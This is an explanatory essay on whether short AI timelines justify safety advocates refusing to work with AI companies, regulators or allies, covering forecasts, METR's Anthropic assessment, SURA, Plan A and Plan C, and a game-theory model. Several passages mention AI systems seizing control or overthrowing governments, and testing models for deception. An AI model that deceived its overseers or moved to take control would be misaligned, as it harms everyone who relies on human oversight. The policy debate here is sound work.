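# Do short AI timelines justify refusing to cooperate with AI companies, regulators or other safety groups?

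## What kinds of cooperation are in dispute, and who is refusing them?

Short AI timelines are forecasts that AI able to transform or endanger the world will arrive within about five years. People who hold such forecasts and fear a catastrophe disagree over whom to work with. Some take jobs at the companies that build the most capable models, often called "labs" (the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), because they want careful people there when AI that powerful arrives. Others think nobody who takes the danger seriously should help these companies at all. Some go further and oppose regulation they consider too weak, or break with fellow campaigners they consider compromised.

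People on both sides often start from the same forecast. Both also count as safety advocates, a term that covers anyone working to reduce catastrophic risk from AI through research, policy work or protest.

### How soon?

A timeline needs a milestone, and forecasters choose different ones, which explains part of their disagreement.

The shortest prominent AI timelines of late 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company forced to choose would keep it over the best human research team in the world. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive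 before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Less than three months earlier, in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest single cause of the change since then was a report by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had in the past (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised its staff), and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of the size they now inferred. This is a reason to treat the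 new date as uncertain, since a model that has just badly underestimated progress could also overestimate it.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, from the newsletter thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He said that if nobody slows down, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also reported that Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months at the present pace.

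Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Outlets disagree about his earlier figures, but his estimate has clearly shortened. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that he told a reporter in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years away.

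The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts at the slow end of the range. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050; the superforecasters' median year was 2047. To count as AGI, a system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks that have economic value, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even allowing for this strict definition, the panel's timelines are much longer than those at the short end. Assuming AGI comes this century, the median expert reached a 25% probability only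 by 2039, so the typical panellist does not hold short timelines by the five-year yardstick.

Recent track records count against the slow forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The panel also answered before METR's report. Evidence from ordinary work counts against the fast forecasts. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal use of AI. He found that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his adjustments) and nine at Google, while extrapolations from benchmarks imply tasks more than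 thirty times as long. Both findings can hold, because AI can improve faster on tests than most people predicted and still be far from replacing a research staff. It is therefore reasonable to give substantial weight to arrival by 2030, but not to be certain of 2027.

The fastest forecasts also assume that nobody slows development on purpose. Whether anybody does depends partly on what advocates, companies and governments can agree on.

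### What there is to refuse

Cooperation comes in degrees, and the weakest form is talking. An advocate can meet a company's staff or a legislator's aides without endorsing anything they do.

Signing a joint statement commits a person a little more, because each signatory lends their name to the others. In 2026, for example, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways of slowing AI development. Mowshowitz regards building such systems as something close to evil, but he reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on thezvi and strongly endorsed its request, which he could do without approving of the signatories' jobs.

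Another form of cooperation is commenting on policy, which means telling officials what a rule should contain and so helping to shape a law that may fall short of what the adviser wants. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts how safety advocates inside regulatory bodies championed the provisions on transparency and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) in the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

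Taking funds creates dependence, and even money that doesn't come from a company can raise suspicion. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of AI safety work. Its founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of Anthropic's co-founders, as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* points out. Transformer, a publication about AI politics that covers the dispute, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

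Outsiders who evaluate a company's models work on its premises and under its confidentiality rules. METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed recent case. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and used most of it to analyse the data. Embedded evaluators work more closely with a company. They are outside assessors with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to having them, and by early December OpenAI had agreed to at least some form of them, according to *AI #197* on thezvi.

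Working for an AI company is the deepest form of cooperation, since an employee contributes labour and often holds shares. Refusing to do so also attracts the most notice. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Texas Public Radio credits his accusation with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies.

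The order is only rough. METR got extensive access inside a company without taking its money, and another group could accept a company's grant without ever seeing its models.

Refusal here means declining one of these forms of cooperation as a matter of policy. An evaluator who will not work for any AI company on any terms is refusing in this sense, but one who turns down a contract because the company demands a veto over publication is only rejecting a bad offer. Conditional cooperation falls between refusal and simple acceptance, with an advocate stating terms in advance and leaving if the other side breaks them.

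METR's bargain let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Outsiders got METR's conclusions about a company they could not inspect themselves, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

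The episode also shows that refusing to cooperate with a company is different from criticizing it publicly. A group can embarrass a company and keep evaluating its models, if its agreement with the company leaves it free to speak. A researcher may also turn down a job at a company without ever criticizing it.

### Who refuses whom

People in the field speak of an inside game and an outside game. The inside game means seeking change from within an institution, by working at an AI company, in government or at a think tank that lobbies for caution. The outside game means applying pressure from outside through protests, hunger strikes and public campaigns. Most AI safety work has been inside game. Protests are still small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended one outside Anthropic's office in March 2026.

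AI companies disagree about how fast to develop AI. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Governments have set up their own institutes to evaluate AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recruited technical staff from leading companies to test models, and other countries copied it. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Researchers at institutes like these can examine powerful models without joining the companies that make them.

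The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, became known for mathematical research on AI safety and now mainly argues for an international halt. ControlAI, which began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, lobbies politicians and doesn't hold demonstrations. It has persuaded British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as extremely critical of the established AI safety world, and of Open Philanthropy in particular. ControlAI therefore plays the inside game with Parliament but the outside game with most of its own field, which is one reason to apply those labels to a group's relationship with a particular institution or community rather than to the group as a whole.

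PauseAI is a network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023. It wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, and it forbids members to break the law. Its American arm, PauseAI US, is led by executive director Holly Elmore and seeks an international treaty. Stop AI, founded in 2024, practises civil disobedience. Police arrested three of its protesters in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI.

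The best-known figure in the AI ethics camp is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute over a research paper in 2020. The camp concentrates on harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring systems, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and some members regard talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms. Safety advocates who want a broad coalition therefore have to deal with people who doubt the premise of their campaign.

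Hardly anyone on this list refuses all cooperation. Elmore comes as close as anyone to rejecting AI companies outright. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Her colleague Felix de Simone also doesn't divide companies into good and bad, because he thinks they are all in the same race. But in the same interview, Elmore said she had just moved from San Francisco to Washington. PauseAI US used to focus on protests outside company buildings, and now spends most of its effort on arranging meetings between constituents and their elected representatives, whom she also meets herself. She seeks to work with politicians rather than companies because she thinks elected governments and diplomacy are the proper means of dealing with the danger.

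Stop AI is more radical and has heckled safety researchers at their own events. But in November 2025, after one of its senior members allegedly renounced nonviolence and tried to buy weapons, the group denounced him and, by its own account, warned both the authorities and the AI companies, so it did not refuse all communication with them.

### Pause, pacing, Plan A, Plan C and SURA

Advocates also differ in what they hope to win by cooperating or refusing. A pause would halt the development of more capable AI models, usually by international agreement. Pacing would slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. At a conference in Washington in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause until scientists have set clear safety rules, while Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, wanted a slower pace and a national regulator. The employees' letter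 asked only for tools that would let governments and companies pace development later, not for a change of speed now.

The blogger Scott Alexander sorts the strategies into two kinds. Plan A covers every plan that works towards a global pause. Plan C covers the rest, which aim to make AI as safe as possible if no pause comes, largely by winning over the companies that build it. Alexander supports both, campaigning for Plan A while preparing for Plan C.

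He called a third position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz quotes the definition on thezvi. Under SURA, a company that accepts the dangers of AI must stop building it even if its rivals carry on. Employees who accept the dangers should quit, whether they work on making models more capable or safer, and even if they think their employer is better than its competitors. A country that accepts the dangers should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do.

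Alexander coined the label SURA to argue against the view, and he adds in his definition that its holders have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about the strategy, replies that few people hold such a pure version of SURA. The arguments over it are mostly about whether people should work for AI companies.

SURA and refusal overlap only in the demand that employees leave. SURA is a demand that people who build AI stop, whereas refusal concerns whether advocates will work with those people or with anyone else. A campaigner who has never worked at an AI company can therefore believe in SURA and still spend her week working with congressional staff, while an evaluator who rejects SURA can still decline a company's money.

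## Does having less time make refusal more or less worthwhile?

Someone who expects transformative AI within three years has an obvious reason to drop any plan that needs ten. Whether she should also stop cooperating with AI companies is less clear, because the effects of having less time don't all favour the same choice. Less time changes how much a refusal can achieve and how much influence she gives up by refusing. It can also weaken a company's reasons for keeping its promises to her.

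### Which strategies pay off in time

In *What timelines to act on*, the AI governance researcher Oscar Delaney argues that different kinds of safety work matter on different timelines. Work on policy inside AI companies can matter even if very little time is left. Work on US government policy matters on nearly all timelines. Efforts to influence middle powers, or China's domestic policy, matter more on medium and long timelines. Those timelines also suit people who are still building careers or enlarging the safety community.

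Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches a similar ranking by comparing worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are worth most in the 2027 world. Outreach to school and college students is worth much less there, as is backing a candidate for a state legislature, who would need years to reach an office with power over AI.

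This ordering seems to favour cooperation with companies, because the fastest work is done inside them and the slowest includes the movement building that many refusers rely on. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a source of many safety advocates, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Even at 25%, a movement would only about double in three years, though it would grow about ninefold in ten. A campaign against AI might grow faster after a frightening accident, but campaigners can't count on one.

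But the ordering assumes that people already hold the right positions. A company's leaders can change a safety rule in a day, so an employee they consult may have an effect almost at once. A student who needs a year to get hired and three more before anyone senior asks her opinion will be too late on a three-year timeline. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for staying in an influential job much more than the case for applying for a junior one.

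Refusal can begin quickly, but it often takes a long time to have its full effect. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made news immediately, but attention reduces the danger only if it changes what companies or governments do. To get a treaty, campaigners have to persuade voters and legislators, and then governments have to negotiate terms and build ways to verify compliance. Much of this has to happen in sequence. Delaney gives such serial dependencies as one reason to work on longer timelines, because extra effort at the end can't make up for a late start.

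He also mentions political tractability. Advocates who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen may prefer to plan for a later one. If they are also confident that AI will arrive before January 2029, when the next president takes office, they can't wait for a friendlier government. They can work with companies or try to build enough public pressure to move a reluctant administration, but they can't tell from the date alone which is more likely to succeed.

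### How many dealings are left

Less time can also undermine trust. Suppose an AI company promises an outside evaluator honest access to its models, and the evaluator promises a fair report that keeps the company's secrets. The company could gain by hiding an embarrassing result, and the evaluator could gain by leaking one.

Game theorists model such a bargain as a prisoner's dilemma. Say each side gets 3 points if both keep the bargain and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they deal only once, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the bargain and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats.

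Repetition can change this. Suppose both sides follow the grim trigger rule, keeping the bargain until the other side cheats and then never cooperating again. Let w be the chance that another dealing follows the present one. Keeping the bargain brings 3 in every dealing, for an expected total of 3/(1 − w). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later dealing, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Keeping the bargain is at least as good whenever w is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

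If w stays the same from one dealing to the next, the expected number of dealings, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − w). A w of 0.5 means two dealings, so a company and an evaluator who deal with each other once a year and expect to have two more years are exactly at the threshold. If they deal monthly instead, they expect 24 dealings, w is about 0.96, and cheating is clearly a mistake. Even with only six months left, monthly dealings give a w of about 0.83. The result depends on how many dealings remain, which depends on both the time left and how often the two sides meet. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who made these results widely known in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), therefore advised people who want cooperation to make their dealings more frequent as well as longer-lasting.

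Cooperation breaks down if both sides know when they will deal with each other for the last time. If that is in December, neither side loses any future cooperation by cheating then. Since both will cheat in December whatever happens in November, they have no reason to behave well in November either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month back to the present. When nobody knows which dealing will be the last, each side always has some future cooperation to lose by cheating.

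Even alarming forecasts leave the end of dealings uncertain in this sense. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. If only such a system would end dealings between two parties, those who deal once a year would still have about a 0.67 chance of dealing again. If they deal monthly and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance that each dealing will be followed by another is about 0.97.

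With these payoffs, cooperation fails despite the uncertainty if both sides can foresee a point after which another dealing will always be less likely than not. It fails from that point on, and then unravels backwards as it does from a known last round. For example, a company might expect to stop needing outside evaluators once AI does its research. This is a reason to distrust promises about the final stretch. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. If that is the plan, the pause would come very late, when outsiders may have few dealings left in which to punish the company for skipping it.

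The payoffs may also change as the date approaches. If cheating could win a company a decisive lead over its rivals, the reward might be 50 instead of 5. Cooperation would then need (50 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 24.5 expected dealings, slightly more than two years of monthly meetings. Some advocates' departures would also do a company little harm. If the company gets 2.9 per dealing after the evaluator leaves, instead of 3, then even with the original reward of 5 for cheating, it needs 21 expected dealings rather than two to make honesty worthwhile. The grim trigger also works only if each side finds out when the other has cheated, which is a reason to want evaluators with enough access to notice.

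The theory gives little support to refusing from the outset, because an advocate who refuses gives up the payoff of 3 that cooperation might have earned her in each dealing. It does support being willing to leave, because a company has less reason to keep its word to an advocate who will stay whatever it does. Conditional cooperation can work even when little time is left, if dealings are frequent and both sides can check on each other. An advocate has little reason to trust a single large promise due just before the end, whether timelines are short or long.

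### Plan A, Plan C and a small model

Apart from the repeated game over whether a company keeps its word, refusal can do good or harm by affecting politics and who remains inside the companies. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sums up Alexander's worry that many actions that make a global pause (Plan A) more likely also reduce the chance of surviving without one (Plan C). Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying that other countries comply. Plan C needs companies full of people who take alignment seriously, the people SURA tells to leave. Mowshowitz accepts that such conflicts exist but says Alexander often claims them for particular actions where there is none.

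A small model can show what the disagreement turns on. Its numbers are illustrative and come from nobody's forecast.

Let a be the chance that Plan A happens. Let sA be the chance of a good outcome if it does, and sC the chance of a good outcome if the world falls back on Plan C. Without refusal, the overall chance of a good outcome is a·sA + (1 − a)·sC. Now suppose that a policy of refusal raises the chance of Plan A by x but lowers Plan C's chance of success by y. The new total is (a + x)·sA + (1 − a − x)·(sC − y). Subtracting the old total gives the net effect of refusal:

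x(sA − sC) − (1 − a − x)y

The first term is the gain from moving some probability from Plan C to Plan A. The second is the harm done in worlds where the pause never happens. In the table, a is 0.1 and sA is 0.9 throughout.

| Case | sC | x | y | Net effect of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C usually works | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.0048 |
| Plan C usually fails | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.0072 |
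| Plan C usually fails, and less time halves x | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0009 |
| Plan C usually fails, and less time halves both x and y | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | +0.0036 |
| Less time lowers sC from 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.0012 |

These effects are all below one percentage point, but their sign determines whether refusal is worthwhile. Two people who agree about the date and about what refusal does can still reach opposite conclusions if only one of them trusts Plan C. Alexander's estimate of a 25% overall chance of catastrophe is close to the case in which Plan C usually works.

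To be worthwhile, refusal has to raise Plan A's chance by more than four times as much as it lowers Plan C's when sC is 0.7, but by only about 1.1 times as much when sC is 0.1.

The initial chance of Plan A, however, hardly matters. If Plan C usually fails and a is 0.01 instead of 0.1, refusal still gains 0.0063. Critics of refusal therefore need to argue that it would do too little to make a pause likelier, not just that a pause is unlikely.

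### What less time does to the numbers

Less time arguably shrinks x. The AI Futures Project's version of Plan A would have the United States and China regulate AI jointly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander presents it as a wish list, not a prediction. Two rival governments are unlikely to build such a regime in a few months, and Forethought expects no binding international agreement on transformative AI in its 2027 scenario. A refusal that would have helped bring about a treaty in 2032 does nothing for Plan A if the crucial decisions come in 2028.

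But x could also grow as the danger becomes more vivid. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it couldn't make its product safe, governments would take this as a strong signal that the company meant what it said about extinction. Such a signal wouldn't take years to arrive, but no company of that size has tried it, so we can only guess how governments would respond. Alexander thinks that SURA may even reduce the chance of Plan A. That would make x negative, and refusal would then be the worse choice unless it somehow helped Plan C. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a modest increase in refusal would not, in expectation, reduce the chance of Plan A.

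The harm to Plan C is just as uncertain. Forethought argues that safety advocates have unusual influence over AI companies now, since many work at or with the leading ones and the field is still uncrowded. On longer timelines, that influence would fade if governments took control of development or Chinese companies moved ahead, as may happen. If so, refusal gives up more influence on a short timeline than on a long one, and y is larger.

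CA23 gives a reason to think y is smaller. Anthropic may have a lead of less than a month to use for safety, so even a careful company could have little chance to use what its safety staff know. New recruits may not gain influence in time to affect anything, as the student's case showed. Mowshowitz thinks reasonable forms of SURA would probably help Plan C too, although he says it is unclear whether the effect would be positive or negative. If they would help, y is negative, and refusal is worthwhile whenever it also makes Plan A more likely and Plan A is the better plan.

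Less time probably lowers sC as well. Forethought expects AI to improve more abruptly if it arrives early, which would leave less time to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. A lower sC favours refusal because there is more to gain by moving to Plan A. In the table, a fall in sC from 0.7 to 0.4 is enough to turn a loss into a gain if x stays the same. However, Forethought also gives a reason to doubt that sC would be lower. AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's models, which are relatively safe because they gain a good grasp of human values from human writing.

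The model also treats the date as fixed, but some forms of cooperation may bring it forward. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Plan C as a race in which the good companies accelerate as fast as they can to gain time for safety work before their rivals catch up. He considers this much the same in practice as the more openly nationalistic argument for racing. If skilled staff speed up that race, their departure gives negotiators and safety researchers elsewhere more time, though very little if rivals would fill the gap at once. That benefit belongs in x, and also in y because a slower race would help Plan C. Mowshowitz thinks racing obviously uses up valuable time, but he considers it debatable how much time it uses and what that time is worth.

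### Choices that are hard to reverse

An employee who is unsure whether to leave an AI company has a reason to stay, because she can still resign next year but may never be able to return once she has left. In the meantime, she may learn something that decides the question. But if she needs a year to find out whether her employer keeps its promises, waiting takes up a tenth of a ten-year timeline and half of a two-year one. With little time left, she may have to decide on poor evidence, and being able to resign later is worth nothing if she would never do it before the important decisions are over.

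Cooperation can have irreversible effects too. A researcher who stays at an AI company can still resign later, but if her work has already sped up the development of a dangerous model, resigning won't undo that progress.

A company's refusal need not be permanent. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a single company stop its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. Keeping its staff and the option to resume would limit the damage to Plan C, though the company would lose some ground while it waited.

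Irving disputes that it would be even easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do, because such a promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals are likely to respond, and companies tend not to do that. The repeated game avoids this difficulty by assuming that each side can see plainly what the other did. With little time left, there may be no chance to correct a misreading, so a simple pause with a clear end may be more practical than a complicated conditional agreement.

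### Planning for more than one date

Nobody knows how much time is left, though this section has so far assumed a single known date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates, because well-informed experts disagree and many are themselves very uncertain. He discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo in which 2028 was the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. That forecast predates the METR report that has since shortened many timelines. Ord's own median was 2038.

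A slow project loses value only in proportion to the chance that it comes too late. Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. Since he sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, the book keeps 80% of its value. Someone who puts that chance at 60% should still count 40% of the book's value. The same reasoning applies to a campaign against AI companies that needs five years to get a law passed, so an early median date for transformative AI justifies discounting the campaign but not dismissing it.

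The timing of important decisions may matter as well as the probability of each arrival date for transformative AI. In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make each later year of her work 40% more effective. If she assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, the degree makes no difference, because five years at 1.4 times the value equal seven ordinary years. If she uses a spread of dates instead, the degree is slightly better than going without it. Its advantage grows when she also weights each period by how many of the important decisions fall in it. Levin takes rough figures for these weights from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who places 15% of the importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036.

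Levin then adjusts for leverage, or how much one person's work can change the outcome. He triples the weight of the years before 2029, when fewer people will be working on the problem, and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. The period before 2029 now has about 44% of the total weight, and the degree becomes the worse choice. Levin admits that his multipliers may be completely wrong, because he adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey. The verdict on the degree therefore depends largely on a guess about leverage, which no forecast of AI progress would remove.

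The Plan A model can also use a range of dates. Since x and y already measure what refusal achieves at a given date, the only further step is to weight the result for each date by its probability. Suppose an advocate thinks Plan C usually fails. If early arrival halves x, refusal loses 0.0009 when AI comes early and gains 0.0072 when it comes late, so she should refuse unless she is more than about 89% sure AI will come early. But if early arrival leaves no time for refusal to help Plan A, x falls to zero and the early loss grows to 0.009. Refusal is then worthwhile only if she puts the chance of early arrival below about 44%, and the chance is higher than that in some of the shortest forecasts. An advocate who thinks Plan C usually works loses by refusing in either case.

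A short timeline therefore doesn't by itself determine whether refusal helps. Under her second set of numbers, the pessimist would turn against refusal if she became more confident that AI would arrive early. Many refusers infer the opposite. Ord argues that the longer AI takes, the more likely it is that other people will be running the important companies and governments, and the less sense it makes for advocates to bend their values to please those in charge today. An advocate who is sure that AI will arrive in 2028 has more reason to deal with the current leaders.

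People who refuse to cooperate because time is short may also lose credibility if their date passes. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, advises people to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal. He expects opponents to call everyone who warned about 2027 discredited if nothing dramatic happens, even those who only called it possible. Someone who breaks with her allies because "there is no time" may need them again in 2029. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, from August 2026, lists choosing whatever minimises regret, instead of what does the most good, as another planning mistake. An advocate leaves every later year out of her decision by asking only how she would feel if AI arrived next year and she had helped to build it.

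Different people can also reasonably plan for different parts of the range of possible timelines. Delaney suggests that people now at leading AI companies or in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all share the same forecast. A senior employee with influence may do best to stay at the company on stated conditions, while a student may do best to turn down its internship and spend the next few years building a movement.

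## Should people who expect catastrophe soon refuse to work for or with AI companies?

Scott Alexander's readers kept asking him why a movement that feared extinction wasn't hostile to the AI companies that might cause it. In 2022, he asked them to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He said AI safety already worked like that. DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers of advanced AI, also had two of the biggest safety teams. People who feared the technology had helped found both companies, as well as Anthropic.

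Alexander thought hostility would backfire. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but hostility might lead them to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Public shaming would also do the most damage to the companies that responded to it, which would help the competitors just behind them. He asked whether his readers would rather get superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates, and admitted that a thirty-year delay might change the answer.

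With eighteen years to go, advocates had time for an alliance that produced results slowly. Someone who now expects dangerous AI in 2028 has to believe that working with the companies will achieve something within about two years.

Others in the field were more open to confrontation. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from December 2022, the researcher Katja Grace argued that her colleagues had dismissed slowing down without enough thought. In 2023, some critics went further and accused safety advocates of lying about how dangerous they thought AI was, to keep their ties with the companies and seem reasonable to politicians.

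Alexander returned to the subject in autumn 2026 with *Against SURA*, his attack on the demand to stop unilaterally. Most of the current dispute consists of replies to it.

### Is it wrong to take part?

Zvi Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously stop, unless they have a very good reason to continue. Many moral rules work this way. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, even if another surgeon would do it if she refused. Philosophers call such rules deontological, because they restrict what a person may do herself instead of telling her to bring about the best result. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, and he allows that a cost-benefit analysis can sometimes justify breaking such a rule. But he thinks that racing to superintelligence breaks one, and that people who race anyway shouldn't pretend otherwise.

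Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 50–60%, but her objection doesn't depend on disaster being more likely than not. She finds the present risk intolerable, and she distrusts anyone who is reluctant to stop first and decide later whether to restart. She also objects to the companies making the choice, an objection that would hold even if alignment were perfect. She says safety staff at Anthropic talk about reaching the next era safely but not about who will control it, and she compares this to a coup against everyone on Earth.

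Vitalik Buterin uses Alexander's earlier writing to argue against him. In the 2010s, Alexander urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin concludes more broadly that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C, in which careful companies race ahead to gain time for safety work, is the exact opposite. Even a reckless company can give the same reason for racing if it trusts its own intentions.

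Alexander compares working at an AI company with using its products, which also helps the company a little. Mowshowitz is appalled by the comparison and regards it as another way of saying that somebody else would do the work anyway. A subscription contributes far less than an engineer's career, but the comparison raises the question of how much involvement counts as taking part. An engineer who plans the next training run is clearly building the dangerous system, while a researcher who tests the same model for signs of deception could make catastrophe less likely, even though she may work alongside the engineer and own the same shares.

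The moral argument for refusing doesn't depend on short timelines. If it is wrong to help build a machine that may kill everyone in 2028, it is also wrong to help build one that may do so in 2050. Short timelines do remove an excuse for helping. A researcher in 2012 could say that her work was remote from any dangerous system and that she would stop long before one existed, but few people at a leading company can say that now.

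An absolute rule would also require a researcher to leave even if her departure made catastrophe more likely. Many people won't accept that. Anyone who would let her stay has to consider what difference her presence makes.

### Talent and legitimacy

Hiring a well-known safety researcher makes an AI company look responsible, which helps it attract engineers who would avoid a reckless employer. Mikhail Samin accuses Anthropic of exploiting this. He says OpenAI once used its nonprofit structure to recruit talented people, and Anthropic now uses its public statements about alignment. In private, he says, Anthropic's lobbyists tell officials much the same about existential risk as OpenAI's do. He urges employees to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics and to ask the officials directly.

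According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered similar criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to firms based in China. Calvin's list included a team designing Anthropic's own chips and deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's examples were sacrifices, though he thinks the company had little alternative in several cases. Both lists can be accurate, since a company that wanted to win the race and also to run it carefully would do everything on them, so Samin's charge of hypocrisy is hard to prove. But people who refuse to work with Anthropic need only the weaker claim that safety staff make it easier for the company to hire people who speed up the race.

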